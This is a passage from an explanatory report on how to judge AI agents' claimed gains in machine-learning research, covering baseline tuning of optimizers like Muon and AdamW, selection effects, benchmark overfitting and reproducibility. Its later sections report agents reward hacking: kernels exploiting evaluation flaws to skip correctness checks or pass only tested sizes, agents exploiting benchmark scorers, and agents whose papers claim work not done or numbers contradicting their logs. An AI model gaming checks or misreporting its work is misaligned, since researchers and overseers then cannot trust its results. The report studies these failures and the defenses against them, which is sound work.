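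Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal effort either. In the film review test, training one neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while one logistic regression took about 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so fifty trials of logistic regression took about as long as two trials of the network. Dodge and colleagues add that people already know which settings suit a popular method, so its trials start from a better range. They doubt there is a simple way to make such a comparison fair, and recommend reporting everything that went into it.

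### Optimizers for language models

The best current evidence on unequal tuning comes from optimizers for training language models. The standard one is AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's weights as a matrix and transform the update to the whole matrix. Many developers have claimed that these newer optimizers train models about twice as fast as AdamW.

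In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers equally thoroughly. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated this until no change helped. They defined the speedup as the amount of training text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

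| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 0.5 billion parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup | not tested |

No optimizer achieved a speedup above 1.4 at any model size. Much of the gap between the claimed and measured speedups came from the baseline. Several of the earlier papers had used AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, and Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in this recipe could make a model with 100 million parameters train twice as fast. That gain is as large as most of the claimed speedups. SOAP's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup was the closest to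 the measured one.

Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings can differ between optimizers. For example, the best value of *weight decay*, which controls how much the weights shrink at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared ordinary Muon with a variant that reduces weight decay during training. With shared settings, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much compute as the variant. After Xin tuned both, it needed 1.03 times as much.

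### Does the speedup shrink as models grow?

AI companies care most about large models, where careful tuning is too expensive. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' experiments, Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Extending the trend, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady speedup of about 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer on the smallest model and then used rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1, so in that case poor tuning hurt the new method. Wen, Hall and colleagues also predicted the settings for their largest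 models from smaller ones, and the full check they describe at 1.2 billion parameters was for AdamW. The decline they measured may therefore be partly a tuning error, although the two experiments also differed in batch size and training length.

Later work supports the idea that the decline is avoidable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant raised the gain to 20–30%, and the gain grew with longer training. It also made the best learning rate more stable across model sizes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) likewise reports diminishing gains for Muon, but it finds that the gains from a different optimizer, ADANA, increase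 with scale, reaching about 1.4 times.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports on much larger models trained at NVIDIA, with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any given word. Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW, contrary to the prediction for 7 billion. The largest model's average coding score rose from 59.0 to 63.5, but its average mathematics score fell from 84.0 to 80.8. Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of their updates, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. The lower loss is good evidence that Muon works at this scale, but the gain might change if each optimizer were tuned separately.

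Xin's experiment shows that the real part of a speedup can grow while the spurious part shrinks. As the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, the gap with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, while the gap after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The share of the advantage that remained after tuning rose from 10% to 21%. These models are tiny, and Xin ran only one seed per setting at the two larger sizes, so the trend may not continue.

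Which optimizer is faster also depends on whether speed is measured by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave Muon and AdamW 23 candidate settings each on two small language models and two image-recognition tasks. With equal amounts of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, AdamW did 3–7% better on the language models, averaged over the run, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. A faster implementation could reverse this, but *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image-type models with up to 15 billion parameters, where AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time although Muon was ahead at every step count.

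Muon was also harder to tune with only a few tries. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how far a random choice among the 23 settings would fall short of the best one. With one try, the expected shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten, it was only 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW.

A measured speedup can have a narrow error interval even if the old method was poorly tuned. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that a variant of Muon needs 2.01 times less compute than AdamW, with an interval from 1.94 to 2.11. The interval comes from resampling the training runs, so it would be just as narrow if AdamW had poor settings in all of them. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift a measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, which is at least half of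 the gain for a claimed speedup of 1.4.

### Counting the effort behind an agent's result

An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments on its own idea while the method it is trying to beat keeps its original settings. To judge the result, a reader needs to know what went into each side:

- Tokens, the units of text that the agent reads and writes. The count should include abandoned attempts and any other models that reviewed or scored the work.
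- GPU hours for all experiments, not only those that led to the winning version.
- Failed runs. If a team starts five agents and one succeeds, the success cost five runs.
- Hours of human work, such as preparing the task, writing the prompt, restarting a stuck agent and deciding which result to publish. Expert hints in a prompt belong here too, since they changed the results in Gideoni and colleagues' prompt test.

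Each side also inherits effort from earlier work. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes that people have heavily tuned the later NanoGPT speedrun records around Muon, which puts a new optimizer at a disadvantage. An agent that improves such a record by adjusting Muon benefits from that tuning, while one that tries a different optimizer has to compete with it. Muon had a similar disadvantage in *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), where researchers replaced AdamW with Muon but kept learning rates chosen for AdamW. They call their results a lower bound on what Muon can do.

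What counts as equal effort depends on the question. If the question is whether the agent's new method is better than the old one, the same agent should tune both with the same budget. Measuring uplift requires comparing the agent with a person who tunes without one, as in the last step of the previous section's ladder of baselines.

The second comparison is hard when AI labor is cheap and compute is scarce. Suppose an agent and a person make equally good improvements to a training program. The agent uses 200 GPU hours, $400 of tokens and 5 hours of an engineer's time. The person uses 50 GPU hours and 40 hours of work. If an hour of work costs $100 and a GPU hour costs $3, the agent's result costs $1,500 and the person's costs $4,150. But if the company's GPUs are always busy, each GPU hour is taken from another experiment and may be worth far more than $3. The person's result is cheaper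 if a GPU hour is worth more than about $21.

Equal GPU hours remain the best choice for measuring uplift, with tokens and human hours reported separately. Equal calendar time would favor the agent, which can work all night and run many experiments at once, and equal numbers of experiments would ignore how long each one takes. With equal GPU hours, the agent can think about each experiment for any length of time, which is a real advantage of cheap labor.

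### Cheap tuning is also a benefit

People often leave methods badly tuned because tuning is tedious, so an agent that does it saves real compute. Anyone training a small model with the GPT-3 recipe could have halved the compute needed by trying other learning rates. In the example at the start of this section, a company that was actually using 140 units per model saves 30 of them through tuning, whether or not it adopts the new optimizer.

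Three measurements are enough to separate the gain from tuning from the gain from a new idea: the old method as people were using it, the old method after tuning, and the new method after tuning. If these are 140, 110 and 100 units, tuning contributes a factor of 1.27 and the new optimizer a factor of 1.10, for a total of 1.40. The factor for tuning counts as AI uplift only if people would not have done the tuning anyway, for example with one of the classical optimizers from the previous section. It is also mostly a one-time gain, because more tuning does little for a method that already has good settings. An estimate of how fast an agent will keep improving training should therefore not assume another factor of 1.27 next year.

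Cheap labor also helps less as models grow. Xin predicted the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones, and the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. For the Muon variant, the error worsened the result by 0.002 bits per byte, a large part of the 0.005 gap between the two methods after tuning. Trying more settings at full size would fix this, but it takes an agent as many GPU hours as it takes a person.

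## Overfitting to the benchmark: when the search learns the test

An agent that tests hundreds of versions of a training program will get some high scores by luck. If it keeps the version with the highest score, that score will, on average, overstate how good the version is, even if every version is only as good as the original. This upward bias is the *selection effect*. A well-tuned baseline doesn't cancel this bias unless the baseline's score is also the best of equally many tries.

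### The arithmetic of the selection effect

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to an image classifier with a true accuracy of 95%, and none of the changes has any effect. Training and testing are noisy, so the measured accuracies vary randomly around 95% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. About two thirds of them fall between 94.8% and 95.2%.

The formula from the previous section for the best of *n* tuning trials also gives the winner's average score here. When the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 0.2 points, so a change that does nothing appears to raise accuracy by 2.51 × 0.2 = 0.50 points, to 95.5%.

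| Candidates with no true gain | Average apparent gain of the winner (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 |

If someone retrains the winner with a new seed and tests it on new images, its earlier luck doesn't carry over. Its score on this second test averages 95.0%, so the whole gain disappears.

Usually some of the changes do help. Suppose the true effects of the 100 changes average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The measured scores then vary a little more, with a standard deviation of 0.224 (√(0.1² + 0.2²)), and the winner appears 0.56 points ahead. The real share of this lead is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. A fresh evaluation would therefore show a real gain of 0.11 points on average.

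The noise comes from randomness in training, which varies with the seed, and from the limited number of test examples. A classifier that is right on 97% of all images will score within about 0.17 percentage points of that on two thirds of random samples of 10,000 images. Retraining the winner with a new seed doesn't address this sampling noise if the test images stay the same.

### How it happened in neural architecture search

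Many NAS papers used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no official validation set. Researchers were supposed to set aside some training images for choosing among networks. Teams that instead picked the best of several finished runs by test score, or stopped training when the test score peaked, were using the test set to make choices. Even careful teams borrowed ideas from earlier papers that had succeeded on the same 10,000 images, so the field as a whole was searching on the test set. The differences between methods were small enough for this to matter. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, DARTS beat random search with weight sharing by 0.09 percentage points.

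Proxy scores caused another problem. Scores from weight sharing were useful only if they ranked the networks in roughly the same order as full training would. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) that weight sharing distorted the ranking so much that it no longer reflected how good the networks were. Fixing this error requires training the candidates in full, because a network that happens to suit the shared weights will suit them again when the proxy test is repeated.

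### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

There is good evidence that reusing a test set does less damage than one might fear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept nearly the same order, and each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost part of their lead over older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Networks found by NAS were among the most accurate on both ImageNet tests.

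*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Kaggle splits the test data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on one part throughout the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. In most competitions the two sets of scores agreed well, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

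Part of the explanation is that going from 100 to 10,000 candidates adds only about a quarter of a point, as the table above shows. Different classifiers also tend to fail on the same images, so a test set with unusually many easy images raises every model's score, and most of that luck cancels in a comparison between two models.

These results may not carry over to agents. Kaggle entrants could submit only a few times a day, could not see the test answers, and knew that a hidden test would decide the outcome. An agent may get a score for each of its hundreds of experiments. It may also choose its own validation data, so that candidates are scored on different samples and sampling luck no longer cancels out when their scores are compared. If it can read the scoring code, it can write a program that works only on the test cases, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do.

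### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

The most thorough measurements for agents come from *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions that agents enter offline. An agent gets a bronze, silver or gold medal if its test score would have earned one against the human entrants. In the benchmark's first results, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts counted. The higher figure includes a kind of selection effect. It fairly describes what the agent sometimes achieves, but a user without the test answers would not know which of the eight attempts to use.

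Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents that spend 24 hours writing and improving solutions to 22 of these competitions. The agents choose among their solutions by validation score. For AIDE, the system that had held the record, validation scores kept rising throughout, while test scores levelled off and declined slightly.

Toledo and colleagues measured the effect of this overfitting by giving four agents access to test scores. When the agents used the scores both to guide the search and to choose the final solution, they won medals 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points more often than without them. When they used the scores only to choose the final solution, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 points. For two of the four agents, this gain was as large as the gain from using test scores throughout, so these agents had found good solutions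 but submitted the wrong ones. Submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores and counting the best result raised the medal rate by about 10 points.

These gaps overstate how much the agents overfitted. Someone who picks the solution with the highest test score also benefits from luck in the test, so there would be a gap even if the validation scores were as reliable as the test scores. The decline over time is better evidence of a problem, but Toledo and colleagues' own agents kept improving in runs of up to five days.

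In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Meta, later investigated what caused the decline. They first reproduced it with agents that picked their own validation data and reported their own scores. They then had a separate program split the labelled data once, give the agents 80% for training, and score every candidate on the same hidden 10%. The program used the last 10% only to choose the final solution after the search had ended. Performance here is the agent's percentile rank, the share of human entrants it beats.

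| Evaluation | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose the data and report their scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points from the new evaluation, slightly less than these averages imply. Either way, the gains are larger than those from using eight GPUs instead of four.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the agents had not been memorising their validation data. If they had, choosing the final solution by the score that guided the search should have worked much worse than choosing by the untouched 10%, but the two methods did about equally well. They blame inconsistent evaluation. Some solutions got an easy split of the data, and others had bugs that gave a perfect validation score whatever the data. The agent kept building on the buggy solutions, which ruined all later progress.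 But the new evaluation fixed the split, hid the answers and took the scoring away from the agents all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing luck, bugs or deliberate gaming. The experiment also covered at most 72 hours, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes a system that wins medals in 76.0% of the 75 competitions in a single run, with 48 hours for each. Its comparison leaves out systems that used feedback from the test set, which the official leaderboard also lists separately. Identifying those systems depends on developers disclosing their methods or publishing their code. The competitions are also old, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the winning solutions, which hiding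 the test set does not prevent. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own results.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. After each five-minute training run, the agent keeps its edit if the score on the validation text improves and undoes it otherwise. In his largest early run, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20.

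Fortune (2026) reported that some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that neural architecture search was far weaker than an agent that can read papers and form hypotheses. This is a fair point about the search, but the rule for accepting changes is open to the same selection effect.

The clearest example is the random seed. One session kept a new seed as an improvement, although any gain from a seed is due to chance and disappears as soon as anything else in the program changes. In a later session the same seed didn't help, and neither did a slower start to the learning rate that had also looked useful before. Another early success was halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. This allows more updates in five minutes, but a run that lasts for days may already have enough.

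Luck could explain many of the individual gains, but most of the total improvement was still real. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a course page, one session lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773 bits per byte. Ferreira and colleagues found that results on this program vary by about 0.002 between seeds. If that is the standard deviation, the best of 100 useless edits would look about 0.005 better than the original, about a quarter of the session's 0.0206 improvement.

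Karpathy also tested whether the changes, which the agent had found on 12-layer networks, worked on a larger one with 24 layers. The time to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup. He described the changes as real but not groundbreaking research. He had missed them despite tuning the program by hand for a long time.

### Exploited scorers

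So far the scorer has measured the right thing with some noise. A scorer can also have a flaw that lets a useless program get an excellent score. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the job. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will keep the ones that do this, whether or not anyone intended it.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, which also made ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a GPU. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, the standard machine learning library. Within days, outsiders tested them, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Another user found that some kernels exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let them skip the check for correct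 answers, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's statement admitting that its system had found ways to trick the evaluation. The correction came quickly because Sakana had published the kernels. Outsiders can't test a speedup that a company reports for its private code.

Better models still have this problem. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improve kernels for 22 tasks on Apple computers, then tested the winners on problem sizes that the search had not used. Of the 53 kernels that had beaten the starting version, 16 (30%) lost their advantage on the new sizes. No prompt had told the models to game the test. Many of the failed kernels checked which problem they had been given, ran fast code for the sizes used in the search,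 and were slow or wrong for other sizes. In *Metal-Sci* (2026), which describes one of the two sets of tasks, a kernel by GPT-5.5 was 2.95 times as fast as the starting version on the sizes used in the search, but only 0.23 times as fast on a new size. Gallego does not count all such failures as gaming. Some are ordinary overfitting, and some are harmless because a kernel for a single size is useful to someone who needs only that size.

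Many scorers are weak enough to allow this. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five agent benchmarks. Given only the task description, leading models could pass 323 of them (16%) by exploiting the scorer.

Models vary enormously in how often their agents take such opportunities. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a reward hacking test covering 20 models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists further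 results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates can't be used directly to correct research claims. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including not only tampering with a scorer but also crossing other boundaries, such as freeing up disk space by deleting a file that another team needs. Cheating can also go undetected. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its search for cheating in old agent runs may have missed cases.

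Even a low rate of cheating matters when people keep only the best of many runs. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and a successful cheat always gets the top score. In 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, it is 98%. A developer who automatically picks the top-scoring run would usually pick one in which the agent cheated, even though nearly all of the runs involved no cheating.

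### Defenses and what they cost

The standard defense is a hidden test that people use once, after the search has ended. This leaves less data for training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues held back a fifth of their labelled examples, but the better choice of solutions more than made up for the loss. A hidden test also becomes less useful over time, because once developers know which systems did well on it, their next system is no longer independent of it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them from entering training data, but outsiders then can't check whether the items are fair.

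Limiting submissions keeps a test useful for longer. In the example at the start of this section, scoring 10 candidates instead of 1,000 cuts the apparent gain from luck from 0.65 points to 0.31. But the agent gets less feedback and must choose among candidates mostly using its own data, which worked badly on MLE-bench when the agents also managed that data themselves.

Re-running the best experiments takes less compute than any other defense against lucky training runs. After 100 experiments, one could repeat the best five ten times each with new seeds, using 50% more compute. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise in each score from 0.2 points to 0.06. If only the new scores decide the winner, the best of five useless changes then appears about 0.07 points better, instead of 0.50. Gideoni and colleagues retested agent scaffolds in a similar way, and one system's apparent lead disappeared.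 Re-running doesn't protect against a flawed scorer, because an exploit will succeed in every repetition.

Developers can guard against exploits by running the scorer where the agent cannot access it and rejecting results that the hardware could not physically produce. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's updated benchmark for GPU kernels, comes with stronger tests and guidance on spotting such implausible speedups. Zhong, Segal and colleagues have AI attack scorers and then fix the flaws it finds. Gallego recommends measuring speed as well as correctness on the unseen cases, and drawing those cases from a range too large for a program to list. All of these measures require engineering work that does not contribute to the research itself.

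Testing a change on a new dataset or a larger model directly measures whether it is useful elsewhere. The same test catches gains that came from a lucky seed, overfitting to the validation data or a misleading five-minute run. In Karpathy's case, each check took about two hours of training instead of five minutes, so it was feasible for the 20 changes that the agent had kept but not for all 700. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the original gain may have been luck or the change may be a real improvement that needs different settings at the new scale, as Muon did when Qiu and colleagues scaled its settings by a rule meant for AdamW.

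The hardest test is adoption in a real training run, where a useless change wastes a lot of money. The Muon optimizer, which set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024, passed this test when the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But adoption is slow, taking most of a year in Muon's case. It also doesn't replace a controlled comparison, because a company that trains one very large model with a change rarely trains a second one without it.

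## Noise and irreproducibility: whether the result happens twice

A change to a training program can beat a well-tuned baseline on a hidden test and still fail to help the next person who tries it. Asking whether a result reproduces can mean three different things:

- *Does the same code give the same number?* This shows whether the published program is complete and whether the hardware or software version matters.
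- *Does a new seed lead to the same conclusion?* This shows whether the gain is larger than the noise.
- *Does an independent team reach it?* A team that writes its own code can show whether the finding depends on something the original researchers did without reporting it.

A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a program with a lucky seed will give the same good result on every rerun, but usually do worse with other seeds. Outsiders can rarely run any of the three tests when a company keeps its code private and redacts its evidence.

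### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose someone trains an old and a new version of a model *n* times each, with different seeds, and compares the averages. Let *σ* be the standard deviation between runs and *δ* the true difference between the versions. The number of runs needed per version is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

With this many runs, there is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ* and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and the 2 is there because both averages are noisy.

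The image classifier in the previous section had seed noise of 0.2 percentage points. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 points requires 63 runs of each version (2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 62.7, rounded up), or 126 in total. With three runs of each, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 0.46 points.

Pairing the runs can reduce how many are needed. Researchers give each run of the new version the same seed and data order as a run of the old one, then analyze only the difference within each pair. If the paired results have a correlation of *r*, the number of pairs needed is *n* × (1 − *r*), where *n* is the number of runs each version would need without pairing.

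| True gain (points) | Runs per version, unpaired | Pairs if *r* = 0.5 | Pairs if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 251 | 126 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 32 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Doubling the gain cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of four. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low, because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of *σ*. Pairing may not help if the new version has a different network structure, because the same seed then produces different starting values and the correlation between paired runs may be close to zero.

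The seed for the starting values is only one source of noise. Bouthillier and colleagues showed in 2021 that data sampling and hyperparameter choice also change which method wins a comparison (cited in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*). Someone who varies only the starting values will therefore underestimate *σ* and do too few runs.

### What NAS papers left out

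Few NAS researchers could run dozens of repetitions, since a single search could take days. Many papers also left out what others needed to repeat the work: the seeds, the search code, the code for training the final network, and the total compute. Li and Talwalkar found such gaps in a survey of recent papers. Biderman and Scheirer describe the neglect of seeds and error intervals as a problem across machine learning.

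Lindauer and Hutter turned these omissions into a checklist of 14 practices. They ask researchers to release both the search code and the final training code without waiting to clean it up, because they may never find the time. They also ask researchers to repeat each search with several recorded seeds, report the mean and standard deviation, name the hardware and software versions, and say how they chose the settings of the search method itself.

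The checklist counts compute from start to finish. If a team runs *k* searches, validates the result of each and trains the winner, the total is *k* × (search time + validation time) + final training time. With four searches of 24 hours, six hours of validation for each and 30 hours of final training, this comes to 150 hours. A paper that mentioned only the successful search would report 24 hours.

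Lindauer and Hutter knew that most researchers lacked the compute to follow all of this advice, so they recommended tabular benchmarks. For the first one, NAS-Bench-101, researchers trained all roughly 423,000 networks in a small search space and published the scores in a table. A search method can then look up a network's score instead of training the network. Anyone can repeat a search hundreds of times without a GPU, and every method gets the same training recipe and hardware.

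The tables could cover only small search spaces, because someone had to train every network in them. The DARTS space has more than 10<sup>18</sup> networks. Methods that share weights between networks, such as DARTS and ENAS, still had to train during the search. On many benchmarks, random search came within 0.5% of the best possible network, which made it hard to tell good methods from bad ones. A later benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, covers the whole DARTS space by training about 60,000 networks and predicting the scores of the rest, but a search may find networks whose predicted scores are too high.

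Nobody can build such a table for an agent that is free to write any code, so repeating an agent's work means paying for another run.

### Whole research attempts vary

Two agents with identical instructions may pursue different ideas and deliver different programs. Retraining with new seeds measures the noise in one program's results, but not how much an agent's next attempt would differ.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured both kinds of variation. They gave agents a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and let them run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The score was the chance that the program ranked a late flight above an on-time one. Each of six combinations of agent and language model made 52 attempts. Within a typical combination, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When the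 researchers reran the agents' finished programs from scratch, the scores changed by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from what the agents did.

When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three attempts each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They would have needed 39 attempts per agent, by the sample-size formula, to confirm the largest difference they saw on one model, and 113 on another. But the agents improved on the starting program by 0.0277 on average, and every attempt that followed the rules beat it. A few attempts are therefore enough to show that an agent can improve a program like this one, but measuring its advantage over another agent or a person takes far more, since people's attempts vary too.

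Rerunning the delivered programs would not have exposed every problem. Ten of the 312 attempts broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, even though those scores came from rerunning the code. On flights from a later year, the delivered programs kept only a third of their gain.

The variation can be much larger on open-ended tasks. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on a programming problem, and its best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. Each run tended to keep refining the kind of solution it had settled on early, so much of the gap remained even after a lot of additional compute. Cai and colleagues then tried periodically starting four copies of the agent from the same files, with the chat history erased, and continuing with the best one. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score and reduced the typical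 variation between runs by more than a third, with the same total budget. But the budgets were about $60 to $1,000 per run, so 63 runs of each of two agents on the most expensive task would cost about $126,000.

Other tasks are far more repeatable. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 ordinary computer tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. In Zhong and colleagues' scientific benchmarks, gains from engineering, such as a stronger network for the Mars images, appeared in every run, while gains that depended on an unusual idea appeared in only some. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents try to rediscover known scientific findings, scores also varied widely across three runs of almost every task. An estimate of uplift may therefore need only a few attempts for routine engineering, but it needs many for new ideas.

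Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of six agent configurations on 500 software problems. A configuration's overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. Most published scores come from a single run, so a rise from 31% to 33% may be luck.

### Models that change and help that goes unrecorded

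A researcher who wants to repeat an agent's work needs the same language model. Most people reach the model through a company's servers, and the company can update or retire it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they could not record which build of the model the servers were running. When they checked for drift, the first and second halves of one group of runs had the same average score to four decimal places. This suggests that the model was stable over a two-day experiment, but it may have changed by the time someone tries to repeat the work a year later. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights, keeping a copy and running it themselves.

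Results also depend on the instructions and human help that agents get. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) discloses both more fully than most. The company let two agents, Codex and Claude Code, work for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The aim in this version is to reach a target in as few training steps as possible while changing only the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

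People intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but some interventions changed the outcome. Early on, people had to tell the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps. Claude Code's record used an optimizer variant, Contra-Muon, that it found only because someone restarted it after it had stopped and it then read the latest public submissions. When the instructions required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Someone who saw only the final program and the word "autonomous" would give the agents too much credit.

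Prime Intellect published the agents' notes, run logs and scripts, so others can check this account. But in a 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found that developers of AI research systems seldom release the seeds, logs and intermediate results that others would need to check a finding.

### Results that the agents did not obtain

An agent's report may not match its experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Nine agents attempted all 15 and submitted a paper, code and logs for each. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own logs. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, while six agents had none pass.

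A paper counted among the 114 failures if it broke any one of the integrity conditions, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent invented its results. The judge was also a language model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second model judge 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. They also checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Deliberate cheating, such as writing a fixed answer into the code, was very rare.

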